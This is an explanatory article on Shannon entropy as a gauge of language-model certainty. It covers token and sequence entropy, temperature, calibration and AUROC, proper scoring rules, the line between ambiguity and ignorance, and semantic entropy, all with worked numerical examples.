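# Shannon entropy as a measure of certainty in language models, and its limits

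## Entropy, next-token distributions and calibration explained

Shannon entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads over its possible outcomes. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in the text so far and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get a new distribution. Calculating the entropy of this next-token distribution takes little computation and doesn't require knowing the correct answer, and many engineers use it or a related measure to gauge how certain the model is. According to *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), such scores now help to choose among candidate answers, weight votes between them, reward models during training and decide when a line of reasoning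 can stop.

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a hypothetical model divides all its probability among five tokens. The numbers are made up, and a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Next token | Probability p | −log₂ p | p × (−log₂ p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.258 |
| a | 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.332 |
| located | 0.05 | 4.32 | 0.216 |
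| the | 0.03 | 5.06 | 0.152 |
| Lyon | 0.02 | 5.64 | 0.113 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 1.07 |

Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined the entropy of a set of probabilities as

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. The quantity −log p, known as the surprisal, is small for an expected token and large for a rare one, so entropy is the surprisal one should expect on average. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits, here 1.07. Natural logarithms give it in nats, here 0.74, and the choice between them is only a choice of unit (one bit is about 0.693 nats). A fair coin has an entropy of exactly one bit. By this measure the next token is slightly harder to predict than a coin toss, although the model favours "Paris" by four to one over everything else together. The four minor tokens hold a fifth of the probability and supply three quarters of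 the entropy.

If the model put all its probability on "Paris", the only term left in the sum would be 1 × log 1, so the entropy would be zero. As Shannon wrote, "only when we are certain of the outcome does H vanish". Entropy is highest when all n tokens have the same probability, 1/n. Each token then has a surprisal of log n, so the entropy is also log n. That is 2.32 bits (1.61 nats) for five tokens and 16.6 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. A distribution is focused when its probability is on few outcomes and diffuse when its probability is spread over many.

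Researchers often cannot see the whole distribution, because companies that serve models over the internet tend to return the probabilities of only the top few tokens. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) assigns the missing probability to a single token called "other". If a provider returned only "Paris" and "a" in the example, "other" would receive 0.10 and the entropy would be 0.92 bits instead of 1.07. Any error from this method is an underestimate, because grouping tokens hides how probability is spread among them.

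### From tokens to whole answers

Each next-token probability is conditional on the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, and the model begins with "It" with probability 0.2, continues with "'s" with probability 0.9 and then with "Paris" with probability 0.95. The string "It's Paris" has probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.17. The probability that the model will name Paris is the sum over all wordings that name it, including "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use the same question to show this difficulty in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*.

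The product of token probabilities also shrinks as an answer gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give an answer a probability of 0.35, and twenty give it 0.12, even if both answers say the same thing. A common remedy, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) describe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, is to take the nth root of the product for an answer of n tokens, which gives both answers a score of 0.9. Another problem is that each token's probability is conditioned on the tokens before it. As Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, when an early token is wrong, the tokens after it may still be highly probable given that token. If a model wrongly writes "Lyon", for example, it can continue with high-probability tokens that then dominate the average.

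Entropy can also be defined at both levels. Token entropy is the entropy of a single next-token distribution, while sequence entropy is the entropy of the distribution over complete answers, treated as strings of tokens. There are far too many possible strings to list, so researchers estimate sequence entropy from a sample of answers, or instead use the mean token entropy along a single answer, which is a different quantity.

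### Temperature

Before a model outputs probabilities it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token. A function called the softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. The person running the model can first divide all the logits by a number called the temperature. For two tokens with logits 2 and 0:

| Temperature | Logits after division | Probabilities | Entropy |
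| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.84 bits |

The same token leads in both rows because dividing the scores by a positive number doesn't change their order, but the entropy rises by more than half. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that, for any single distribution, entropy never falls as the temperature rises. As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability collects on the leading token (if there is no tie), and at very high temperatures the distribution approaches uniform. Raising the temperature makes a model look less certain without changing what it has learned, so an entropy figure means little unless the temperature is also reported.

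Lowering the temperature at each step can raise the entropy of a whole answer instead of reducing it. Mattei and Loureiro show this with a toy model that writes two tokens, each either 0 or 1. The first token is nearly a coin toss, with 1 slightly ahead at 0.51. The second is also nearly a coin toss if the first was 1, but almost fixed if the first was 0. Lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to start with 1, which leaves the second token hard to predict. The entropy of the two-token sequence rises from about 1.52 bits at temperature 0.5 to about 1.55 bits at temperature 0.1. Whether the effect is sizeable in real language models is an open question.

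### Calibration and ranking

A forecaster is calibrated if their probabilities match how often events happen. For example, events they give a 70% chance should happen 70% of the time. Here is an imaginary record of a hundred rain forecasts.

| Stated chance of rain | Forecasts | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 70% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 90% | 30 | 21 | 70% |

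The forecaster is calibrated at 50% and 70% and overconfident at 90%. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, summarised such tables with the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each row. For this forecaster it is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. They found that the average confidence of the large image classifiers of the time was much higher than their accuracy. On most of their datasets, fitting a single temperature on held-out examples removed most of the calibration error without changing any of the predicted classes.

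The method applies directly to a language model when the whole answer is one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. For free-form answers, Nakkiran and colleagues first group sampled answers by meaning and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They then check whether, for example, answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A model can be calibrated over tokens without being calibrated over meanings.

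Calibration cannot be read off entropy itself. An entropy of 1.07 bits is not a promise to be right with any particular frequency, and somebody has to convert it into a probability before anyone can check it. What one can check at once is whether wrong answers tend to have higher entropy than right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve": the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one, with ties counting half. A score that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Take five answers:

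| Answer | Entropy (bits) | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 | yes |
| B | 0.5 | yes |
| C | 0.9 | no |
| D | 1.1 | yes |
| E | 1.6 | no |

Pairing each of the two wrong answers with each of the three right ones gives six pairs. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in every pair except C and D, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

AUROC depends only on how a score orders answers. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) uses it because the confidence that models state in words is often on the wrong scale but still orders answers usefully. However, a score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model reports 99% confidence in A, B and D, which are right, and 95% in C and E, which are wrong. Every right answer outranks every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1, but the model's average confidence is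 about 97% and its accuracy is 60%. Similarly, *Calibration*, a 2019 paper on clinical prediction, warns that risk models can separate patients well and still overestimate everyone's risk. A score can also be perfectly calibrated without ranking answers at all. If a model reports 70% for every answer and is right 70% of the time, its AUROC is 0.5.

AUROC also depends on which answers are pooled. Zhou and colleagues imagine two questions with ten answers each. On the easy question, nine answers are right, and all ten get a certainty score of one. On the hard question, one answer is right, and all ten get a score of zero. The AUROC is 0.9 for the twenty pooled answers but 0.5 within each question, because every answer to the same question has the same score. Such a score can be used to identify the harder question, but not to pick the best answer to it.

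### Ambiguity, ignorance and kinds of model

A distribution can be diffuse for unrelated reasons. One is aleatoric uncertainty, or answer ambiguity, where the spread comes from the question itself because the outcome is random or more than one answer is correct. Shorinwa and colleagues give the example of a fair coin toss. The right forecast for the coin has one bit of entropy, and no amount of training data would justify a lower figure.

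Model ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, is the gap between the model's distribution and the correct one. Shorinwa and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, for the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2. It answered 6. The correct digit is 5, but rounding to seven places gives 6, which may explain the answer. The question has one fixed answer, and better training could close the gap entirely. A model that hasn't learned the digit might spread its probability evenly over all ten digits, giving an entropy of 3.32 bits, but it might also put nearly all of its probability on 6, giving an entropy close to zero.

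A base model has been trained only to predict text. Post-training is the later training that turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model, using examples, human preferences or rewards. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. Every token in it has its own distribution, and Del and colleagues let their models write up to 60,000 tokens per attempt. Anyone who wants one entropy figure for such an attempt must decide which tokens to average over.

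### What "certain" may mean

*Top-b* (2026), a paper on how to choose the next token, states that low entropy implies a confident model and high entropy an uncertain one. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) interprets entropy the same way, but adds that a model may be confident of each token and still uncertain of what its answer will mean. In the claim that low entropy means the model is certain, "certain" can mean at least three different things.

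Token entropy directly measures how certain a model is about what comes next, but some of that certainty is only about spelling, because the start of a long word leaves few likely ways to finish it. Zhou and colleagues found that when a word takes several tokens, the later tokens get higher certainty scores on average than the first, in all five models they tested.

A model may instead be certain of the answer even if it is uncertain how to word it. In the example at the start, "a", "located" and "the" could all open sentences that go on to name Paris ("a city on the Seine called Paris"). If they always do, the model gives Paris 0.98 and Lyon 0.02, and the entropy over cities is 0.14 bits, compared with 1.07 bits over tokens. Entropy over meanings is called semantic entropy.

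Certainty can also mean that the model is likely to be right, which is what an engineer who filters answers by entropy needs to know. That likelihood depends on the facts as well as on the distribution. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) cautions that low entropy can accompany either a sound conclusion or a premature commitment to a wrong path. For example, a model that puts 0.99 on 6 for a digit of the square root of 2 is certain of both the next word and the answer, but it is wrong if the correct digit is 5.

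## The theoretical case for treating low entropy as certainty

Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p, is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Many other formulas share these properties, including one minus the top probability, which is simpler. Using entropy to measure a language model's certainty therefore requires a reason to prefer it to the alternatives, as well as a reason to take the model's probabilities seriously. The usual reasons come from communication theory, forecasting theory and the way developers train language models.

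### Three requirements for a measure of uncertainty

Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, considered someone who knows the probabilities of some events and nothing else about which will occur. He asked three things of any measure H of that person's uncertainty:

- H is continuous, so a tiny change in the probabilities never makes it jump.
- When n outcomes are equally likely, H grows with n.
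- If one choice breaks down into two successive choices, H for the whole is H for the first stage plus the weighted average of H for the second.

Shannon illustrated the grouping requirement with three outcomes of probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can choose among them in a single step. One can also toss a fair coin and, only if it lands tails, choose between the last two outcomes with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Each outcome is as likely as before, so the uncertainty should be the same:

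H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3)

The factor of ½ is there because the second choice comes up only half the time. In bits, the equation is 1.46 = 1 + ½ × 0.92.

The only formula that meets all three requirements is −K Σ p log p, where K is a positive constant that sets the unit. The proof starts with equal probabilities. Choosing among eight equally likely outcomes is the same as making three choices between two equally likely outcomes, so it has three times the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Generally, a choice among sᵐ equally likely outcomes has m times the uncertainty of a choice among s. The only increasing functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm, so a choice among n equally likely outcomes has uncertainty K log n.

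The derivation handles unequal probabilities by dividing the outcomes into equally likely slices. Outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 get three, two and one slices. Picking one of the six slices directly has uncertainty K log 6. Picking an outcome first and then a slice within it has uncertainty H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + K(½ log 3 + ⅓ log 2). The grouping requirement makes these equal, and solving for H gives the formula. The same method works for any rational probabilities, and continuity extends the formula to irrational ones.

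Of the three requirements, grouping does the most to single out entropy. One minus the top probability meets the other two but fails grouping, because in the example above it gives 0.50 when the choice is made in a single step and 0.67 when it is made in two stages. Grouping also gives the exact error from lumping hidden tokens together as "other". The error is the probability of "other" times the entropy inside it, or 0.10 × 1.49 = 0.15 bits for the "capital of France" prompt.

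Shannon called the theorem and its assumptions "in no way necessary for the present theory" and said the real justification for the definition lies in its implications.

### Entropy as code length

The main implication is that entropy limits how short an encoded message can be on average. Shannon took a source that produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and gave them the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111. The average length is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 3 = 1.75 binary digits per letter, which equals the entropy of the source. He proved that no code can have a lower average. When the probabilities are not powers of 1/2, a code for long blocks of letters can come as close to the entropy as one likes.

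An ideal code uses −log₂ p binary digits for an outcome of probability p, and the entropy is the average number of yes-or-no answers needed to learn the outcome. Shannon also showed that, for most purposes, one can treat long messages of N symbols as if there were only 2^(HN) of them, all equally likely. Similarly, a next-token entropy of 1.07 bits is equivalent to an even choice among about 2.1 tokens.

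This reading assumes that the probabilities are right. Suppose the sender keeps the same code, but all four letters are equally common. The average length becomes (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 digits. The true entropy is now 2 bits, but the probabilities used to design the code still have an entropy of 1.75 bits. Anyone who relied on that figure would expect shorter messages than they get, and could not detect the error from the code alone.

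Shannon discussed a machine that prints the digits of π. It can produce only one message, so its entropy is zero. An engineer who ignores where the digits come from and treats all ten as equally likely each time needs 3.32 bits per digit, the maximum for ten possible digits. That number depends on how much of what could be known about π the engineer uses. A language model's entropy likewise comes from the model's own probabilities, whether or not they match anything outside the model.

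### The loss that an honest forecaster expects

Statisticians reach the same formula by asking how to reward forecasters so that they report their true beliefs. A scoring rule gives a forecast a number based on the stated probabilities and the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no other forecast has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one.

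Some scoring rules that look sensible reward forecasters for exaggerating their certainty. Suppose the reward is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who believes there is an 80% chance of rain expects a reward of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 from reporting 80%, but 0.80 from reporting 100%.

Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, doesn't have this fault. Let q be what the forecaster believes and p what they state. The loss they expect is −Σ q log p. If they were honest it would be −Σ q log q. The difference between the two is

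−Σ q log p + Σ q log q = −Σ q log(p/q)

For natural logarithms, log x is never more than x − 1, so the right-hand side is at least −Σ q(p/q − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0. It is zero only when p and q are the same. The forecaster therefore minimizes their expected loss by stating q, and that minimum, −Σ q log q, is the entropy of their forecast.

With a belief of 80%, the forecaster expects to lose 0.72 bits by saying 80%, 1.00 by saying 50% and 1.34 by saying 99%.

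This result connects entropy with certainty more closely than the coding argument does. A sincere forecaster who gives a low-entropy forecast expects to lose little. But that expectation is based on the forecaster's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Someone who sincerely gives 99% to a false statement expects to lose 0.08 bits and actually loses 6.64.

### What training adds

A forecaster can be honest and badly informed, so the argument still needs a reason to think that a model's probabilities resemble the real ones. Pretraining supplies it. Developers feed a model real text, compute the log loss on each token that actually came next, and adjust the model to lower the average. Let p* be the true distribution of next tokens after some stretch of text, and p the model's. The expected loss splits in two:

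−Σ p* log p = −Σ p* log p* + Σ p* log(p*/p) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

The first term is the entropy of the text itself, which no change to the model can affect. The KL divergence is the gap from the forecasting argument, and it is zero only when p equals p*. Lowering the expected loss therefore means reducing the KL divergence, averaged over contexts. (In the example of the wrong code, the 2.25 digits are 2 bits of entropy plus a divergence of 0.25.)

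How close training brings a model to p* has to be measured. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared the losses of 77 public models and 98 small character-level ones on the same recent web text. They estimated the entropy of the text, H(p*), at about 0.32 nats per byte, with a range of 0.26 to 0.33. Within each family of public models, the loss in excess of this entropy shrank as a power of model size, and their fitted curves imply that a model ten times larger has 36% to 51% less excess loss. The weak point, which they acknowledge, is that nobody can observe H(p*) directly, so the size of the remaining gap depends on an estimate.

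Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, compared models' average entropy with the average surprisal of the tokens that actually follow, which doesn't require the floor. The two averages would be equal if a model's probabilities were the true ones. The team scored 32-token passages from old books and scientific documents with four base models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. Surprisal exceeded entropy by zero to 4%, both with 16 tokens of preceding text and with about a hundred kilobytes. Over that range of context, entropy fell by 1.3 to 1.5 bits per token and surprisal fell with it, so the extra certainty that came with more context was warranted, at least on average. The averages could still agree if the models were overconfident in some places and underconfident in others, and Lufkin and colleagues say that theirs is not a test of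 calibration.

All this supports the claim that a base model's entropy tracks how unpredictable text is, but it doesn't yet follow that low entropy means certainty about facts.

The distribution p* describes what people write. If a misconception appears in print more often than its correction, a perfect predictor of text will give the misconception a higher probability. The loss is also an average over all tokens, most of which state no fact. An excess loss of 0.05 nats per token might come entirely from 1% of tokens with an excess of 5 nats each. If only one continuation was possible at those tokens, the model gave it a probability of about 0.7%. Those tokens could easily include obscure names and dates.

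Entropy also mixes the two terms. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a predictor that ignores the preceding text and always assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, but its entropy is high mostly because it ignores the context, not because the text is unpredictable. The argument also applies only to base models, because post-training usually optimises something other than log loss on ordinary text.

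### Other measures, other verdicts

Even if the probabilities are exactly right, certainty can reasonably be measured in more than one way. For example, an even split between two outcomes may count as more or less certain than a distribution with one likely outcome and three unlikely ones, depending on the measure.

| Measure of uncertainty | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | More certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
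| Shannon entropy | 1.00 bits | 1.36 bits | the even split |
| Brier entropy, 1 − Σp² | 0.50 | 0.48 | the clear favourite |
| One minus the top probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | the clear favourite |
| Shannon entropy divided by its maximum, log n | 1.00 | 0.68 | the clear favourite |

Shannon entropy is higher for the distribution with a clear favourite because its three less likely options, with 3.32 bits of surprisal each, raise the average. The other measures give those options less weight.

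These alternatives come from rules for scoring forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery show that every proper scoring rule has its own entropy, the loss that an honest forecaster expects under that rule. The Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950, is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the outcome. If outcome i occurs, the score is 1 − 2pᵢ + Σp². Averaging over i with the forecaster's own probabilities gives 1 − 2Σp² + Σp² = 1 − Σp². A rule that gives a one-point penalty whenever the most probable outcome fails to occur has an expected loss of one minus that outcome's probability.

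Conversely, any bounded concave function of the probabilities is the entropy of some proper scoring rule, so Shannon entropy, which corresponds to log loss, is one of infinitely many options. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave the general form of these rules for finitely many outcomes in 1956, and Gneiting and Raftery later completed the characterisation. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) concludes that choosing a measure of uncertainty means deciding which proper score suits the task.

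The choice of log loss has some justification. It is essentially the only proper scoring rule that depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome, and not on how the forecaster divided the rest, a result that Gneiting and Raftery credit to Bernardo (1979). Developers also minimise log loss in pretraining, so Shannon entropy is the model's expected loss, in the same units, if its probabilities are correct. A rule that scored only whether the most likely outcome happened would be useless for training, because a forecaster who believes 70% could state 99% without penalty.

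A model trained with log loss can still be read by another measure, because every strictly proper rule has its minimum at the same p*. An engineer who will use the model's most probable answer, and cares only whether it is right, should look at the top probability. If the probabilities are correct, that answer is right 70% of the time in one case and 50% in the other. Log loss also ignores how the rest of the probability is distributed, which can be a fault. It gives no credit for probability placed on "sofa" when the text has "couch". Gneiting and Raftery note that atmospheric scientists have argued for rules that give credit for near misses.

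In practice people often use several measures together. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026), which describes a method for deciding when a model should reconsider a multiple-choice answer, computes both entropy and top probability and observes that a high top probability "usually implies low entropy". With two options, each measure determines the other. With a large vocabulary, the same top probability can occur with very different entropies. A model that gives 0.7 to one token has an entropy of 0.88 bits if a single other token holds the remaining probability, and 5.9 bits if the remainder is spread evenly over the rest of a 100,000-token vocabulary.

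### When exactly one answer is right

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2026) proves when entropy can be used as a proxy for knowledge of the answer. It uses distributions over answers instead of tokens, and counts all the wordings of an answer as one. The split is the same as before, but p* is now the distribution of correct answers, H(p*) is the ambiguity of the question, and KL(p*‖p) is the model's ignorance.

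The question "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one correct answer, insulin. So p* puts all its probability there, H(p*) is zero, and the divergence reduces to −log p(insulin). When a question has only one correct answer, the model's ignorance is its log loss on that answer.

High entropy then guarantees ignorance. If the entropy is at least δ, the top probability cannot exceed a ceiling that Tomov and colleagues call α. The right answer's probability cannot exceed α either, so the ignorance is at least −log α.

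Suppose there are two possible answers and the entropy is 0.50 nats. Probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 give this entropy, since 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50, and any more lopsided pair gives a lower entropy. The model therefore assigns the right answer a probability of at most 0.80, so the loss is at least −ln 0.80 = 0.22 nats. If the right answer is the one with probability 0.20, the loss is 1.61 nats.

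The guarantee weakens as the number of possible answers grows, because many unlikely answers can raise the entropy while one answer keeps most of the probability. At 0.50 nats, the minimum loss is 0.13 with four possible answers and 0.06 with a hundred. The theorem also does not imply that the model's most probable answer is wrong. A model with probabilities (0.80, 0.20) is partly ignorant even when its most probable answer is correct.

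Low entropy carries no such guarantee, since a model can be sure of the wrong answer. What Tomov and colleagues prove is that this cannot happen often if the model's average loss is small. Let γ be the least top probability that an entropy of δ or below allows. (This requires δ to be at most log 2.) If the favourite is wrong, the right answer has at most 1 − γ, and the loss is at least −log(1 − γ). Too many such errors would push up the average. Among low-entropy answers, the share whose favourite is wrong is therefore at most

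average loss ÷ (−log(1 − γ) × share of answers with low entropy)

With the threshold at 0.50 nats, γ is 0.80 and a confident error has a loss of at least 1.61 nats. If a model has an average loss of 0.30 nats and gives low-entropy answers to 80% of questions, confident errors can make up at most 0.30/1.61, or 19%, of all its answers, which is 23% of its low-entropy answers. With an average loss of 0.10 nats, at most 8% of the low-entropy answers can be wrong. A stricter threshold also helps. Below 0.056 nats, the most likely answer has a probability of at least 0.99 and an error has a loss of at least 4.61 nats. If 60% of answers fall below this threshold and the average loss is 0.30 nats, at most 11% of them can be wrong.

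If the average loss is 1.5 nats, however, the limit at the original threshold is above 100% and rules out nothing. The average also has to come from the same kind of question. If a model has a small loss on popular trivia but a large one on the side effects of rare drugs, the small loss on trivia is no reason to trust a low entropy on a drug question. The theorem makes low entropy good evidence only where there is already reason to think the model mostly knows the answers.

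### When several answers are right

"Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several defensible answers, including metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors, and some are more common than others. Both guarantees fail here, and Tomov and colleagues show that no calculation on the model's distribution can replace them. Their two-line proof starts with any distribution p over K answers and any score computed from p alone.

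- If the correct distribution is p itself, the model's ignorance is KL(p‖p) = 0.
- If the only correct answer is the one with the smallest probability in p, that probability is at most 1/K, so the ignorance is at least log K.

Both cases have the same p, so they get the same score. This is true whether the score is Shannon entropy, Brier entropy or the top probability, so switching between these measures doesn't help.

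With two answers, A and B, the numbers look like this (in nats):

| Model's probabilities for A and B | Entropy | Ignorance if only A is right | Ignorance if only B is right | Ignorance if both are equally right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.61 |

If only A is right, the model's ignorance falls as its entropy falls, but if both answers are equally right, ignorance rises as entropy falls, and the model with the lowest entropy is the most ignorant. Tomov and colleagues point out that ambiguity alone doesn't prevent us from measuring ignorance, because someone who knew that the correct distribution was uniform could calculate the model's ignorance exactly, and would treat low entropy as a bad sign. But users seldom know how ambiguous a question is.

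The worst-case proof shows that for any given score, some correct distribution would make it misleading. It doesn't show how often such distributions occur, though in the paper's own tests on ambiguous questions, entropy did little better than guessing. Outside knowledge can also restore the guarantees. For example, anyone who asks for a digit of the square root of 2 knows that it has only one correct value. The guarantees rarely hold for token entropy, because most sentences can continue in more than one acceptable way.

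One way to get more information is to consult several models and measure how much they disagree. The standard measure, mutual information, is the entropy of their averaged forecast minus the average of their separate entropies, so it cannot exceed the entropy of the averaged forecast. Strong disagreement therefore implies high entropy, which means ignorance when only one answer is right. But suppose metformin and sulfonylureas are each the correct answer half the time. If one model assigns all its probability to metformin and another assigns all of its to sulfonylureas, they disagree as much as two models can, even though their averaged forecast is exactly right.

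Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divide the average excess loss of the separate models into the part that pooling their forecasts removes and the excess loss of the pooled forecast. Disagreement measures only the part that pooling removes. In the example of the two drugs, each model is badly wrong by itself, and the disagreement shows how much it would gain from the other. An error that all the models share produces no disagreement, as when they all give 0.99 to the same wrong answer.

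In their measurements, both parts shrank as models grew, but the shared error shrank faster, so disagreement reflected a rising proportion of the total. Among the larger public models, disagreement also ranked passages by the model's ignorance better than entropy did. They estimated that ignorance using a separate reference model's predictions in place of the true distribution, so their ranking would have missed any error that the reference model shared with the others.

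## What entropy cannot distinguish, in theory

Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on what the outcomes are. A split of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits whether the outcomes are two cities, two spellings of the same city, or rain and no rain. The proof by Tomov and colleagues relies on this, because the same probabilities can be exactly right for one ambiguous question and badly wrong for another. Entropy also loses information when a question has only one correct answer.

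### Wording and meaning

Suppose that every string a model could write in answer to a question has exactly one meaning. To produce the string s, the model has to give an answer with its meaning, m, and also word it as s. So p(s) = p(m) × p(s given m). Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over all the strings gives

H(strings) = H(meanings) + H(strings given meaning)

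This is Shannon's grouping requirement, with the choice of meaning as the first stage and the choice of words as the second. The last term is the average entropy of the wordings within each meaning, weighted by the probability of each meaning.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, compare two imaginary sets of answers to "What is the capital of France?" In nats:

| | Three cities | Two cities |
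| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers | Paris 0.5, Rome 0.4, London 0.1 | Paris 0.5, It's Paris 0.4, London 0.1 |
| H(strings) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| H(meanings) | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| H(strings given meaning) | 0 | 0.62 |

(The two terms on the right add up to 0.95 only because of rounding.) When the model says Paris, it picks the short wording with probability 5/9 and the long one with probability 4/9, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The model says Paris with probability 0.9, so the wording term is 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.62. London has only one wording, so it adds nothing to this term. About two thirds of the entropy therefore comes from the choice of wording, which doesn't matter to the person asking. Entropy over strings can be the same for a model that gives its best answer a probability of 0.5 and one that gives it 0.9.

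The wording term can also give the more certain of two models the higher entropy. If a model is certain of an answer but equally likely to phrase it in any of sixteen ways, its entropy over strings is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. A second model that gives two answers equal probability, and always words each of them the same way, has an entropy of 1 bit. A filter that rejected everything above 2 bits would reject the first model's answer and accept the second's.

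The wording term is never negative, so the entropy over meanings can't be larger than the entropy over strings. If the strings have an entropy of 0.1 bits, the meanings have at most 0.1 bits, and we can know this without sorting the answers by meaning. High entropy over strings is ambiguous, because the model may be uncertain about the meaning or only about the wording.

An engineer can shrink the wording term by telling the model to reply with one letter or one name, which leaves almost no choice of words. Otherwise the term varies with the length of the answer, so it can change how questions rank, whereas adding about the same amount to every score would leave the ranking nearly unchanged. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the usual correction, dividing surprisal by length, amounts to assuming that uncertainty doesn't depend on length, which is true for some tasks and false for others.

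Their own solution is semantic entropy, which requires a rule for deciding when two answers mean the same thing. They count two answers as one if each implies the other in the context of the question. The context matters because "Paris" isn't a statement by itself, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same thing as "The capital of France is Paris".

The equation above holds for any way of sorting strings into groups, so it can't determine which way is right. Suppose a model is asked about the first Moon landing and answers "1969" half the time and "July 1969" the other half. The second answer implies the first, but the first doesn't imply the second, so under the two-way rule they have different meanings and the entropy is 1 bit. Someone who only wanted to know the year would count them as one meaning, with an entropy of zero.

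Rewording a question can also change the entropy over phrases without changing the entropy over meanings. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, imagines a model that assesses a patient. It gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15 with one prompt, but 0.20 and 0.40 with a reworded prompt containing the same information. The most probable phrase changes, although the total for an urgent case is 0.60 both times. If the remaining probability is 0.25 for routine follow-up, 0.10 for insufficient information and 0.05 for everything else, the entropy over phrases rises from 1.98 to 2.04 bits, while the entropy over meanings stays at 1.49 bits.

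### The next word and the answer

The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its surprisal is the sum of their surprisals. Averaging over all the strings that the model could write gives the chain rule for entropy:

H(string) = H(token 1) + H(token 2 given token 1) + H(token 3 given tokens 1 and 2) + …

Each term is the token entropy at one position, averaged over the texts that could come before it. The sum measures the total uncertainty, but any single term may have little to do with the answer.

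A model might open every reply with the same ten tokens, such as "Thank you for your question. The correct answer is", and then name one of two cities with equal probability. The entropy is zero at each of the first ten tokens and 1 bit at the eleventh, where the model gives its answer. Someone who looked only at the first token would conclude that the model was completely certain. The mean over the reply is 0.09 bits, which also looks like certainty, and a longer opening would lower it further.

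Measuring entropy only where the answer appears works when the format is rigid, as in a multiple-choice question that requires a single letter. In ordinary prose, the position can be hard to find. If a model is equally likely to answer "an apple" or "a pear", the choice is made at the article, so the entropy is 1 bit there and close to zero at the fruit.

The same thing happens on a larger scale when a model gives its verdict first. Suppose it starts with "Yes" or "No" with equal probability, then writes forty tokens of justification that are almost determined by that first word. Entropy will be low throughout either justification, even though the two contradict each other.

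The reader of an answer usually wants the entropy of the final answer given the text so far. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) define this quantity separately from the next-token distribution. They also found that reasoning can stay coherent from step to step while drifting away from the right answer. One way to estimate the answer's entropy is to stop the model at some point, let it finish the text many times from there, and count how often it reaches each answer.

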